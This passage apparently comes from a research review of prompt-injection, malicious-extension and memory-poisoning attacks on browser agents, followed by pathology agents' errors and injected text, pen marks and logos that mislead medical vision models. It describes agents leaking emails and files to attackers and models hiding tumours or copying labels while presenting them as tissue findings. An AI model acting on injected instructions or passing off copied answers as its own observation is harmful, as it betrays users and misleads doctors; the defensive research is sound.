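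In the version that Gulf News and SecurityWeek share, OpenAI had blocked the agent from clicking the final button to buy the tablet, but not from asking Rufus to order it. Rufus received an ordinary request from a customer's logged-in account, with nothing to show that a third party had prompted it, and placing orders is a normal function of a shopping assistant. A safeguard that covers only the browser agent's own clicks therefore becomes less reliable as more shops add assistants that can act on written requests.

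### Malicious browser extensions

A browser extension, a small program that a user installs to add a feature such as ad blocking, can be a route to the agent even if the agent resists every instruction on a web page. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) summarises BragJack, a demonstration by Gal Weizman of Forever Security in which one malicious extension took over the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude's extension. Most prompt injections compete with the user's request, but BragJack supplied a complete set of instructions itself. Depending on the product, the extension could then read local files and browsing history, take screenshots, use the camera and microphone, or have the agent summarise the user's emails and send the summary out.

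The makers paid Weizman more than $20,000 in rewards, and Google and Microsoft issued patches. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes the same five targets.

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that Manifold Security found a narrower weakness in Claude for Chrome in July 2026. The extension offers nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it did not check that the click came from a person. Another extension could therefore start a task and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity under the default settings, and critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, because Claude would then read the data silently.

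All these attacks work only if the user has installed an extension that is malicious or later becomes so. An extension with permission to read every page could already steal a lot of data without an agent. The agent matters most when the extension has few permissions, or when the agent can reach something that extensions normally cannot, such as local files.

### Memory that carries an attack into later tasks

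The attacks so far do their damage while the agent is working on one task, or soon afterwards. Many agents also keep notes or records of their work, so that they can use a customer's address or a successful series of steps again. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the process with a memory *M* that the agent updates after every session. Before session *t*, which begins with the user's request *x*<sub>t</sub>, the software retrieves

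$$c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t),$$

where ρ is the retrieval method and *c*<sub>t</sub> is the material that the agent receives along with the request. A page the agent read in session 3 can in this way influence session 9, on a different site, after the user has forgotten the page.

Such an attack succeeds only if the agent stores the attacker's material, then retrieves it and acts on it during a later task. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) measures the two steps separately, inspecting the memory to check the first and making a related request in a new session to check the second. *MemVenom* (2026), which covers memories that combine pictures and text, adds that the retrieved material must outweigh everything else the agent sees at that moment. Shereen and colleagues faced much the same difficulty with the page they planted in a document store.

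The clearest published success rates are for an attack called MINJA, in which the attacker is another user of the agent and has no direct access to its memory. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that the attacker got malicious records into the memory 98.2% of the time, and that the full attack succeeded 76.8% of the time on average. These figures apply to agents that store different users' records together. A personal browser agent would not normally do this, so they are weak evidence about the danger from a web page.

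Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied that danger with an attack called eTAMP, which needs neither access to the memory nor a shared store. During an ordinary task, the agent views a manipulated page, such as a product listing, and stores a record of it. When a later task on another website resembles the earlier one, the agent retrieves the record and the planted instruction takes effect. Promptfoo's *Observation Poisons Agent Memory* lists six tested models, including GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-122B. Agents became up to eight times more susceptible when clicks failed to register or text arrived garbled, according to AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions*. Both problems occur on real websites without an attacker.

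The attacker may not need to experiment on the victim's agent. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) assumes an attacker who can only publish material, and cannot question the agent or see its answers. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, a security research group, demonstrated that a web page could plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory. AlgeriaTech reports that the instructions survived restarts and made the agent send the user's later conversations to the attacker. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab found that text planted in memory files could attack current and future sessions, though its effectiveness varied with the system, the model and the attacker's aim.

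Poisoned memory does not have to contain an instruction. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* gives the example of a document stating that employees normally re-enter their passwords on a certain website to keep their WiFi connection. The agent stores this as company policy and may later repeat it to the user. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe a phishing page that imitates the user's bank and gives a false telephone number. The agent may recognise the page as fraudulent at the time, but weeks later it may remember the number without its source.

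Roesner and Kohlbrenner found the conditions for this attack in Comet, though they did not carry it out. Their test pages each mentioned animals liked by a fictional Alice, and when they asked Comet which animals she liked, it combined answers from several earlier pages. One false page among them would probably have added a false animal to the list, and a filter that looks for commands would not catch that page.

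### Evidence of attacks on real users

Nearly everything above comes from researchers who attacked test pages or accounts under their own control. These demonstrations show that the products had weaknesses, but not that criminals have exploited those weaknesses. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* notes that Zenity's research did not confirm widespread exploitation.

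Incident databases can blur the distinction between attacks and demonstrations. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, describes the flaws as "causing significant harm to users' privacy and property". Its source was Zenity's conference presentation, and an AI system wrote the summary. A count of attacks that included such entries would also include demonstrations.

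There is better evidence that people plant instructions and that users of these browsers encounter ordinary fraud. Murray found hidden instructions in real files and web pages, though that does not show that an agent obeyed them. In October 2025, the security company LayerX tested browsers on real phishing pages. AI Shield Daily's *ChatGPT Atlas Blocks Only 1 in 17 Phishing Attempts* (2026) reports that Atlas blocked 5.8% of them, compared with about 47% for Chrome and 53% for Edge. The test measured the browser's filter, not the agent's judgement, but it suggests that Atlas users were more exposed to phishing than Chrome or Edge users.

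The shortage of confirmed victims is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. In Zenity's demonstration on Comet, the agent sent the user's files to the attacker and still returned the answer the user expected. The website involved would have recorded a normal login and normal clicks. A user who later found money missing might blame a stolen password, and an investigator would need the agent's record of the pages it read to show otherwise.

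## How pathology agents examine a slide, and their errors without an attacker

A pathology agent usually produces only a report, so the harm comes when a doctor acts on a wrong one, whereas a misled browser agent does harm through the accounts it can reach. The report can be wrong even if nobody has marked the slide or altered the image file, because the agent sees only part of the tissue in detail and may misjudge what it sees.

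A WSI can measure 100,000 pixels on each side, or ten billion pixels in all. At one vision token for every 28 × 28 pixels, the rate in the ZAYA1 recipe, it would need

$$\left(\tfrac{100{,}000}{28}\right)^2\approx 12.8\ \text{million tokens},$$

about 50 times the longest input described for Qwen3-VL. A thumbnail 1,024 pixels wide would fit, but each of its pixels averages more than 9,000 original ones. At high magnification a cell nucleus is a few dozen pixels across, so in the thumbnail it fills only part of a single pixel.

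### Summarising every tile

One solution is to encode all the tiles and give the language model a summary. In *SlideChat*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced what they describe as the first vision-language assistant for whole slides. It combines the tiles' features into one representation of the slide and answers questions from that.

A single summary can lose fine detail. Alawode, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-HWSI*, therefore keep features at four scales. Their software divides a slide at 20× magnification into regions 4,096 pixels square, and each region into 256 tiles. It drops tiles that closely resemble the rest of their region, and separate encoders then produce features for cells, tiles, regions and the whole slide. The language model receives all of these with the question:

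$$Z=[z_{\text{cell}},\,z_{\text{tile}},\,z_{\text{region}},\,z_{\text{slide}},\,z_{\text{text}}].$$

On SlideBench-BCNB, a set of 7,247 questions about breast cancer slides, the model answered 57.6% correctly with slide-level features alone and 68.7% with all four. A single summary of the slide evidently loses detail that matters, and it gives a doctor no way to see which piece of tissue led to the answer.

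### One slide through PathAgent

The other design lets an agent choose what to look at. *PathAgent* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) combines three existing models without further training. PLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a text, selects tiles. Patho-R1, a VLM trained on pathology, describes them. Qwen3-4B, a language model, plans the search and gives the answer. It receives only the descriptions with their coordinates and magnifications, never the image.

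One published example is a multiple-choice question about the type of carcinoma in a slide of breast tissue. The options are invasive ductal carcinoma, papilloma, "no special type" and fibroadenomatous changes.

1. The software cuts the slide into tiles at 5× magnification. PLIP scores each tile against the question, and the best-matching 10% go forward with Patho-R1's descriptions.
2. The descriptions mention a tumour and a duct but not the type of cancer. Qwen3-4B judges the evidence insufficient.
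3. It lists what is missing and asks to see one area at 20×.
4. PLIP selects from the magnified tiles, and Patho-R1 reports dark nuclei of varying size with inflammation and fibrosis around them.
5. Qwen3-4B answers "invasive ductal carcinoma", judges the evidence sufficient and stops.

If magnification would not help, PathAgent can instead search the tiles it has not yet examined, for up to five rounds. On SlideBench-BCNB it averaged 1.21 rounds per question, so at most 21% of the questions led to a second search, and most answers depend on the first selection of tiles.

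Chen and colleagues describe SlideSeek, in which a supervisor plans the search, several explorers scan suspicious regions in parallel, and a reporter writes up the findings. *Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models* (Buckley, Weihrauch and colleagues, 2025) describes GIANT, an agent that uses a single general-purpose model. GIANT starts with a thumbnail of the slide, then repeatedly chooses a rectangle to enlarge and receives that part of the image, for up to 20 steps.

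### Tissue the agent never visits

The analysis of the breast slide would have failed at the first step if PLIP had left out the tiles containing the tumour. *EviPathBench* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of error on 190 breast cancer slides on which pathologists had outlined the tumour. A VLM rated every tile at 2.5× for signs of a tumour. The software kept the six highest-rated tiles, then the top three within each of those at 10×, and the top two within each of those at 40×. Gemini-3-Flash, the best model tested, retained 52.2% of all tumour tiles at 2.5×, 18.5% at 10× and 2.0% at 40×.

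The last figure looks worse than it is because the search can end with at most 36 tiles at 40×, while a large tumour may cover thousands. On a subset of 45 slides, a perfect scorer with the same limits would have retained 3.0% of the tumour tiles, compared with 2.2% for Gemini. A few typical tumour tiles may also be enough for a diagnosis. The danger is greater when the decisive finding is small, because wrongly discarding a region at low magnification also removes every tile within it, and the search cannot go back.

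Models did much worse when they had to navigate for themselves. Liao and colleagues described a finding in words and asked four VLMs to locate it. They scored each answer by dividing the area its box shared with the pathologist's box by the total area the two boxes covered. Patho-R1 never gave a valid location, and no model averaged above 0.09 at any magnification. At 10× and 40×, the models searched within a larger region that a pathologist had marked, and simply choosing the middle of that region scored 0.25 and 0.28. Doubling the number of views for the three models that gave valid locations lowered eight of their nine average scores.

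Choosing regions still helps somewhat. When Chen and colleagues replaced PLIP with random selection, PathAgent's accuracy on SlideBench-BCNB fell from 54.7% to 45.0%. In a blinded comparison of 50 cases, a pathologist preferred GIANT's regions in 24, random ones in 7 and neither in 19. Using random regions had a smaller effect on GIANT's answers. Its accuracy fell from 32.3% to 26.5% at naming the cancer type and from 57.0% to 54.7% on questions written by pathologists, though the second difference could be due to chance.

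The wording of the question can also change the search, because PLIP matches tiles to text. For example, pathologists use both "invasive ductal carcinoma" and "infiltrating ductal carcinoma" for the same disease. In *PathLang*, Cheng, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested nine models of this kind on five datasets and found their performance highly sensitive to such rewording. Six pathologists had checked that the different versions meant the same thing.

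In *SlideBank*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that explores a slide once, before anyone asks a question, and records whether findings such as tumour necrosis are present, absent or unknown, with the coordinates of the supporting tissue. It then retrieves the relevant records for each question instead of searching the slide again. When Zhao and colleagues phrased questions in six ways, SlideBank answered more than 99% of them consistently, compared with 88.7% for SlideChat.

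However, the consistency test was lenient. A question passed if any three of the six answers agreed, which would happen about 65% of the time with random guesses among four options. SlideBank's best accuracy on the original questions was 52.8%, so many of its consistent answers must have been wrong. A mistaken record can affect every later question about the slide.

### Findings described wrongly

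An agent may find the right tissue and still describe it wrongly. PathAgent is especially vulnerable to this error because Qwen3-4B cannot view the tile to check Patho-R1's description.

Liao and colleagues tested seeing and reasoning separately, using multiple-choice questions with four options. When models had to match an image to the pathologist's description of it, the best score was 63.5%, compared with 93.6% for pathologists. When models received the pathologist's written findings from three magnifications and had to choose the diagnosis or a related detail, the best score was 93.4%, compared with 96.6% for pathologists. The comparison with pathologists is approximate because they answered only a subset of the questions, but the best model score was much lower on the image task. A language model that reasons well from correct findings can still produce a poor diagnosis if its agent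 describes the image inaccurately.

Patho-R1 scored 20.2% on the matching task. A model that cannot recognise tissue should score about 25% by guessing, so the lower score may partly reflect trouble with the answer format. Patho-R1 scored 43.7% on a smaller set of similar questions, but neither score gives much reason to trust its descriptions unchecked.

### An early guess that steers the search

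The question about the breast slide already assumed a carcinoma. Qwen3-4B's explanation for magnifying one area also referred to "the carcinoma" there, before the model had enough evidence to name a type. PathAgent writes its own search terms after the first round, so a wrong guess can lead it to tiles that resemble the guess and away from those that would contradict it.

Buckley and colleagues asked a pathologist to review 28 records of GIANT's reasoning on open-ended cancer diagnoses. The pathologist found that the agent sometimes fixed on a diagnosis early and reinterpreted contradictory findings to fit it. Buckley and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

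Adding a specialist model does not necessarily correct an agent's wrong guess. Buckley and colleagues gave GIANT access to CONCH, a pathology model that scores how well an image matches each of several descriptions. Accuracy rose from 54.1% to 63.7% for identifying organs but fell from 32.3% to 18.6% for naming the cancer type. GIANT supplied the candidate diagnoses, so if they were all wrong, CONCH could still rank one of them highest and GIANT could treat that as confirmation. The evaluator that read the same planted caption as a web agent had a similar weakness.

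### Claims that no viewed region supports

The final report can also contain findings absent from the tissue the agent viewed. The pathologist who reviewed GIANT's records found repeated references to skin structures, such as hair follicles or glands, that were not there. GIANT also often labelled an ordinary edge of the tissue a "margin". In a cancer report, a margin is the edge of what the surgeon removed, and tumour at the margin can mean that some cancer remains in the patient.

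The PathAgent example shows a subtler form of the problem. Invasive cancer is cancer that has broken out of the duct into the surrounding tissue, but the published extracts from Patho-R1's descriptions never mention tumour cells outside the duct. They describe inflammation and fibrosis as a common response to the invasive nature of the carcinoma, which assumes the invasion. The final answer was correct, but this evidence does not establish it.

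A pathologist could use PathAgent's saved coordinates to open the tile and look for the invasion. Without such a check, written reasoning can make an unsupported answer more convincing.

### Accuracy on other tests

Buckley and colleagues tested several systems on five sets of questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the first three sets, this is balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each category so that common categories do not dominate.

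| System | Cancer type, 30 options (221 slides) | Organ, 20 options (191 slides) | Prostate cancer grade, 6 options (197 slides) | SlideBench sample (183 slides) | Pathologists' questions (76 slides) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlideChat | 3.3 | 4.7 | 17.0 | 70.5 | 37.5 |
| PathAgent | 9.3 | 38.9 | 19.2 | 49.5 | 44.5 |
| GIANT with GPT-5 | 32.3 | 54.1 | 23.4 | 58.0 | 57.0 |
| TITAN | 88.8 | 93.4 | 27.0 | 39.0 | 43.8 |
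| GPT-5 without the slide | 2.3 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 54.0 | 45.3 |

SlideChat did best on SlideBench, whose questions came from the same automated process as SlideChat's training data. On the first three tasks, it scored about as well as a system that always gives the same answer. TITAN, a specialist model that classifies whole slides but does not converse, was far better than any agent at naming the cancer type, but no system graded prostate cancer well. TITAN's organ score may be inflated because its training included slides from the same collection.

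Buckley and colleagues designed GIANT, and two of them wrote the pathologists' questions, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and a newer one might do better in the same loop.

Results for the same system can differ greatly between papers. Chen and colleagues report that PathAgent identified the tumour type on SlideBench-BCNB 87.5% of the time, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured 50.8%. Alawode and colleagues report 63.3% for SlideChat on prostate grading, compared with 17.0% in the table. Differences in prompts, slides or answer extraction could explain these gaps, but the papers do not show which. A hospital therefore cannot assume that its own installation will match a published accuracy, even on the same task.

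### Correct answers without the image

Some questions depend little on the slide, as the last row of the table shows. GPT-5 answered 54.0% of the SlideBench sample correctly without any image and 58.0% when given the slide through GIANT. On both SlideBench and the pathologists' questions, GPT-5 without the slide scored slightly higher than PathAgent with it, although the differences could be due to chance.

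A model can often guess the answer from the wording of the question, the options offered and its knowledge of which diseases are common. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, measured this on five older sets of questions about cropped images by comparing

$$G=A_{\text{image}}-A_{\text{text}},$$

the accuracy with the image minus the accuracy without it. Gemini-3-Pro averaged 76.0% with images and 53.5% without, and GPT-5.4 averaged 68.1% and 46.9%. Random answers would have scored 32.2%. Nearly half of Gemini's margin over guessing was therefore available from the text alone.

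Training on pathology can raise a model's score without making it use the image more. Patho-R1 builds on Qwen2.5-VL. On one test set, it scored 11.5 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5-VL with images and 17.3 points higher without them, so the gain from seeing the image shrank from 21.1 points to 15.3. Averaged over all the test sets, that gain shrank only from 12.6 points to 11.6. In one example, Patho-R1 gave the same correct answer with the right image, a blank image, an unrelated image and no image.

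These results mean that overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model reads tissue, although the models do use the images, since every model Zhang and colleagues list did better with them. Guessing from the text fails when a patient has a rare disease, or a common disease in an unusual organ. Zhang and colleagues collected 13,139 questions for a stricter benchmark and kept 6,356 after removing invalid items, duplicates and questions that language models could answer without the image.

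### Differences between laboratories

A model can also learn shortcuts from the image itself. Laboratories cut tissue to slightly different thicknesses and stain it more or less strongly, and scanners differ in colour and sharpness. A patch encoder's features can therefore reflect the laboratory as well as the disease.

Suppose one hospital supplied most of the aggressive cancers in a training set, and its slides are slightly more purple than the others. A classifier could learn to associate purple with aggressive cancer. It would then score well on new slides from the same hospitals but fail at a hospital whose slides are stained differently. Randomly splitting the slides into training and test sets would not expose the problem, because the same hospitals would appear in both.

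A high score on such a test therefore cannot show how a system would perform in a new laboratory. Liao and colleagues took their 190 breast slides from a private collection, so the models had probably not seen them in training, but results from one collection cannot show how accuracy varies between hospitals. Neither they nor Buckley and colleagues scanned the same glass slides on different machines, so their results cannot separate the effect of the scanner from differences between patients.

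## Words written on slides and other medical images

A model has to train on many slides before it can link a hospital's stain or scanner with a disease. A pen note on the glass is a much easier shortcut because a VLM can read it. If a pathologist has written "2/9" beside the tissue to record that two of nine lymph nodes contain cancer, the model can copy the count without examining the nodes. A copied count will be wrong whenever the note is wrong for that slide.

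Researchers began to study such incidental prompt injections after experiments with deliberate ones, in which someone adds a command to a medical image to change the diagnosis.

### Commands hidden in images of cancer

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested whether a written command could make a vision language model overlook a tumour. They used images from 18 patients with cancer, three for each of six image types: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and stained tissue. The model had to describe the image and fill in a template that asked about abnormalities. The command told it to name the organ but report it as healthy. The researchers placed the command in the user's prompt, beside the medical image, or in a separate image sent just before it. Some versions used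 tiny or faint text that a person could easily miss.

The study made 594 attacks on four models from 2024, and a doctor judged whether each answer reported the tumour. The ASR here is the rise in the share of tumours missed:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=M_{\text{command}}-M_{\text{clean}}.$$

| Model | Tumours missed, clean image | Tumours missed, with command | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
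| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The paper gives 33% for Claude 3 Opus, although the rounded miss rates imply 35%. Subtracting the clean miss rate excludes tumours the model would have missed anyway, so these figures are lower than if the study had counted every wrong answer after an attack. The doctor did not count an answer as harmful if the model openly stated that it was leaving out abnormalities as instructed, since that would alert the reader. All 18 images showed cancer, so the study could not measure false alarms.

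Faint text worked about as well as conspicuous text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. On Claude 3 Opus, the miss rate was 69% with conspicuous text but 14% with faint text, which is lower than the rate for clean images. The model probably could not read the faint text, and the difference from clean images may be due to chance.

Tissue images had the highest attack success rate of the six types, averaging 61% across the models, compared with 32% for ultrasound and endoscopy. But there were only three tissue images, all from Wikimedia Commons, and the only statistically significant difference between types was between ultrasound and CT. The result is good evidence that the attack can work on tissue images, but very weak evidence that they are more vulnerable than scans.

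Clusmann and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model to behave ethically. This reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 35 of 54 scenarios (64.8%) to 15 (27.8%). It did not help the other three models. Neither did a second copy of the model acting as a supervisor, which looked for malicious content and could replace the first answer. The supervisor received the same image and could be misled by the same command.

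### How many slides have writing on them

A deliberate attacker has to alter the image before it reaches the model, but pathologists routinely write on slides for purposes such as counting lymph nodes, recording a tumour's stage or outlining tissue for genetic testing. In *A pen mark is all you need*, a preprint from December 2024, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues measured how common these marks are and how they affect a model's answers. The journal NEJM AI published the paper in 2025 under another title.

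Five German pathology institutes each checked at least 100 randomly chosen cases from the previous five years. On average, 30.1% of cases included a marked slide, and 18.1% of all slides had marks. Of the marked slides, 66.6% had readable text and 44.7% had marked regions of tissue, and some had both. The researchers also examined 3,795 slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research archive. On average, 11.6% had pen marks, ranging from 0.9% for ovarian cancer to 32.8% for prostate cancer. The archive may understate how often pathologists write on slides, because contributors could have erased marks or cropped images before uploading them.

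The German figures imply that about 12% of slides have readable text. If 2% of those notes are wrong for the tissue shown, the number of exposed slides in every 10,000 is

$$10{,}000\times 0.181\times 0.666\times 0.02\approx 24.$$

The 2% is an assumption, and the survey did not check whether the notes were correct. A note might be wrong because someone copied it from another slide or the pathologist later revised the finding. Not every note could mislead a model about the diagnosis, since the text in the archive included case numbers and institution names. The estimate would fall to 12 if only half of the notes stated a finding, and would rise to 60 if 5% of all notes were wrong.

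Correct notes, which are far more common, cause a different problem because they let a model score well without examining the tissue. Suppose a model diagnoses half of all slides correctly from the tissue but copies the answer whenever a note supplies one. If every readable note stated a diagnosis and 98% were correct, the model would score about 56% on the 10,000 slides, with the extra six points coming from the pathologists' handwritten notes. Zhang and colleagues found that models can also answer many pathology questions from the wording of the question alone.

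### True labels, false labels and logos

To measure the effect of a written label, Clusmann and colleagues made three versions of each slide image, with no label, a true label and a false label. They added the labels digitally, in a handwriting style, on a blank part of the image. The three tasks were to give the stage of a bowel tumour (14 patients, five options), count the lymph nodes containing breast cancer (13 samples, up to 20 options) and identify the mutation in a thyroid cancer (15 slides, three options).

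The researchers also replaced the handwriting with the logo of an invented cancer centre. They showed the models 15 slides of prostate cancer and 15 of ovarian cancer, and asked them to choose the organ from five options. In the false version, prostate slides bore the logo of a national ovarian cancer centre, and ovarian slides bore that of a national prostate cancer centre. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

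| Test | Label | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour stage | None | 38 | 50 | 68 |
| Lymph nodes | None | 31 | 36 | 23 |
| Mutation | None | 60 | 93 | 38 |
| All three tasks | False | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three tasks | True | 100 | 100 | 84 |
| Organ | None | 30 | 43 | 18 |
| Organ | False logo | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Organ | True logo | 90 | 90 | 100 |

In the mutation task, nine of the 15 cancers had a mutation in the gene BRAF, so a model could score 60% by giving that answer every time. Claude 3 Opus scored exactly 60%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 93%, which suggests that it could see a real difference in the tissue, but it got every slide wrong when the label was false. Borderline cases do not explain the errors on the other two tasks either, because the false labels for stage and lymph nodes were at least two steps from the correct ones.

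The logos changed the answers almost as much as the notes did, even though a logo identifies an institution and records no finding about the tissue.

The researchers asked the models to flag anything suspicious or contradictory. The models flagged slides with false labels significantly more often than slides with no label only on the mutation task. Telling the models to examine only the tissue and disregard labels and watermarks was no more useful. With false labels or logos, accuracy across all the tests rose from 4.2% to 4.7% for Claude 3 Opus and from 2.8% to 6.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and stayed at zero for GPT-4o. With true labels or logos, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 91% to 100%, so it apparently relied on the labels more after being told to ignore them.

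The study's 3,888 observations come from only 72 cases. It tested three label versions of each case on three models, three times under each of two prompts. The digital handwriting was also clear and on a blank background. Real notes are often abbreviated, smudged or partly over the tissue, and a model that cannot read them would be less likely to copy them.

### Why a short note can outweigh the tissue

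The size of the writing may be part of the explanation. Suppose a slide image covers a 25-millimetre width of glass and a pathologist has written on it in letters 3 millimetres high. In a thumbnail 1,024 pixels wide, each letter is about 120 pixels tall, while a cell nucleus fills only part of a pixel. The model can read the answer written on the slide but cannot make out the cells in the tissue. Clusmann and colleagues sent each slide as a single reduced image, so their models worked under roughly these conditions.

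A pathology agent that enlarges parts of the slide might behave differently. GIANT would probably see the note in its first thumbnail, before choosing which regions to enlarge. An agent that receives only small tiles at high magnification might never read the note, because one letter would be about 12,000 pixels tall in the full image, so a tile would contain only part of a pen stroke. Clusmann and colleagues did not test either design.

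The way VLMs process text in images may also contribute. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) compares the internal activations of five open models on images containing text and on the same images with the text painted out. A single direction accounted for up to 72.9% of the variation in these differences. Removing the text signal from Qwen3-VL-4B improved its object counting by up to 6.9 percentage points, which suggests that reading can interfere with other visual tasks. The models had only 2 to 8 billion parameters, and counting did not improve in all of them.

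### When a model should trust a label

Following a label is sometimes sensible. Suppose there are two equally likely diagnoses, and the tissue suggests one while the label states the other. If the model reads the tissue correctly with probability *a*, the label is correct with probability *r*, and their errors are independent, the odds in favour of the label are

$$\frac{r\,(1-a)}{(1-r)\,a}.$$

If a label is right 98% of the time and a model's own reading of the tissue is right 60% of the time, the odds favour the label by about 33 to 1 when the two disagree. If the goal is only the most probable diagnosis, the model should follow the label. If the model's reading were right 99% of the time, the odds would be about 2 to 1 against the label, and the model should follow its own reading. The models in the pen-mark study were mostly poor at reading tissue, so their reliance on labels is easier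 to defend than the zeros in the table suggest. Half the labels in the experiment were false, but the models received each image separately and could not learn how unreliable the labels were.

This defence fails when a hospital wants the agent to check a pathologist's work. An agent that copies the pathologist's note will agree with it whether it is right or wrong, and the hospital will think it has two independent opinions when it has only one. Clusmann and colleagues add that a model can present the copied answer as though it came from the tissue, even with a convincing biological explanation. A doctor reading the report would then have no reason to look for the note.

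Whether a written label is useful context or gives away the answer depends on the agent's task. A note that the sample came from the liver helps an agent decide whether a tumour started there or spread from elsewhere, but it reveals the answer if the task is to identify the organ. An agent can reasonably use a label as context if it discloses this in its report, but it should not use the label in place of the observation it was asked to make.

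Doctors are supposed to consider a patient's history when they read an X-ray, but even this legitimate context can influence a model too much. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that paired X-rays with the histories of patients who had the opposite diagnosis. Accuracy fell to between 17% and 34%, below random guessing for every model tested, which suggests that the models were following the mismatched histories. Altering the image reduced accuracy much less.

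### Tests on newer models

The two studies by Clusmann and colleagues used models that are now old. In February 2026, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues ran a larger set of tests on somewhat newer models, reported in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (2026). They collected 100 short clips of operations and colonoscopies and gave four VLMs tasks such as finding objects left in the abdomen, detecting bleeding or polyps, and judging the surgeon's technique. The attack added a false status line in the corner of the video, styled like the output of an automatic detection system.

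The table gives average accuracy across all tasks, in per cent, according to how much of the clip showed the false line.

| Model | None | First frame | Last frame | First half | Whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 | 71 | 73 | 54 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74 | 61 | 57 | 29 | 22 |
| o4-mini-high | 65 | 44 | 39 | 30 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 70 | 39 | 59 | 26 | 16 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was much less affected by the attack than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and sometimes included a warning in its answer that the text did not match the video. Its accuracy still fell by 30 percentage points when the false line stayed on screen. A false line in only the first of about 750 frames in a typical clip reduced o4-mini-high's accuracy by 21 points.

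In the bleeding tests, a false line stating that no bleeding was visible reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77%. On images without bleeding, a line stating that there was bleeding reduced its accuracy from 90% to 67%. Qwen2.5-VL was more easily misled into false alarms, and its accuracy fell from 70% to 3%. Text disguised as a surgical equipment readout affected both Gemini models less than the conspicuous line did, but it misled o4-mini-high just as badly.

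Asking the models to reason step by step had mixed effects. They had to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of any blood before giving a verdict. This raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% and lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 77%. The test used only ten clips, each run three times, so the fall for o4-mini-high amounts to about four answers.

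The attacks also caused errors in the written assessments, particularly those of flow and quantity. The researchers conclude that the false text corrupts the model's perception before the model reaches a verdict. The model may instead adopt the false verdict first and then write observations to fit it, which would produce much the same output.

More recent commercial models did no better in a test on skin images. In April 2026, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026, *AI in Dermato-Oncology*) gave Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 close-up images of 26 melanomas and 26 harmless moles. Accuracy was 58 to 62% on the unaltered images, where guessing would score 50%. It fell to between 0 and 1.9% when one small word in the corner gave the wrong diagnosis. Putting the word only in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the picture, had almost the same effect. Güler and colleagues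 used the companies' ordinary web interfaces and could not determine how the metadata reached the models. Whole-slide images also have metadata, so removing the writing from the picture may not be enough to prevent these errors.

The false word made the models' answers more consistent. When each query was repeated three times, the answers disagreed in 15 to 25% of cases on unaltered images, but in at most 1.9% with the false word present. The models' stated confidence did not fall on average, and GPT-5.4's rose by about six points. Asking the model again, or asking how sure it is, would have made the wrong answer look more reliable.

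Güler and colleagues call their design a worst case, because the attacker always knows the true diagnosis and the prompt forces a choice between two answers. The models also had little ability at the task even without an attack. The contrast with surgery fits the odds calculation above, since Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised all the visible bleeding without an attack and kept most of that accuracy under one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's collapse on thyroid mutations does not fit the calculation, so a model that is good at a task can still be vulnerable.

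Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, obtained similar results with ten models and 600 brain scans. When the image contained a visible false report, every model found a tumour in every healthy brain. Text invisible to people raised the median false-alarm rate from about 41% on clean scans to 84%. Defensive prompts lowered this rate to 67%, but three models still gave a false alarm on every healthy scan.

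### Medical training and the use of tools

The pen-mark study tested only general commercial models. *Potential weakness of popular AI models*, a statement by EKFZ for Digital Health, the research centre that co-led the study, suggests that models trained specifically on pathology are presumably less prone to this error. The evidence for this is limited and mixed.

*Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare* (Shiroshima and Takemoto, 2025) compared MedGemma, a medically trained model from Google, with three general-purpose models. Written commands succeeded 38% of the time on MedGemma, 48% on Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% on GPT-5 and 69% on Claude 4.1 Opus. Shiroshima and Takemoto suggest that medical training increases resistance, but they tested only one medical model and used 18 cases, only three of them pathology images. The ranking also changed when they altered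 pixels instead of adding text.

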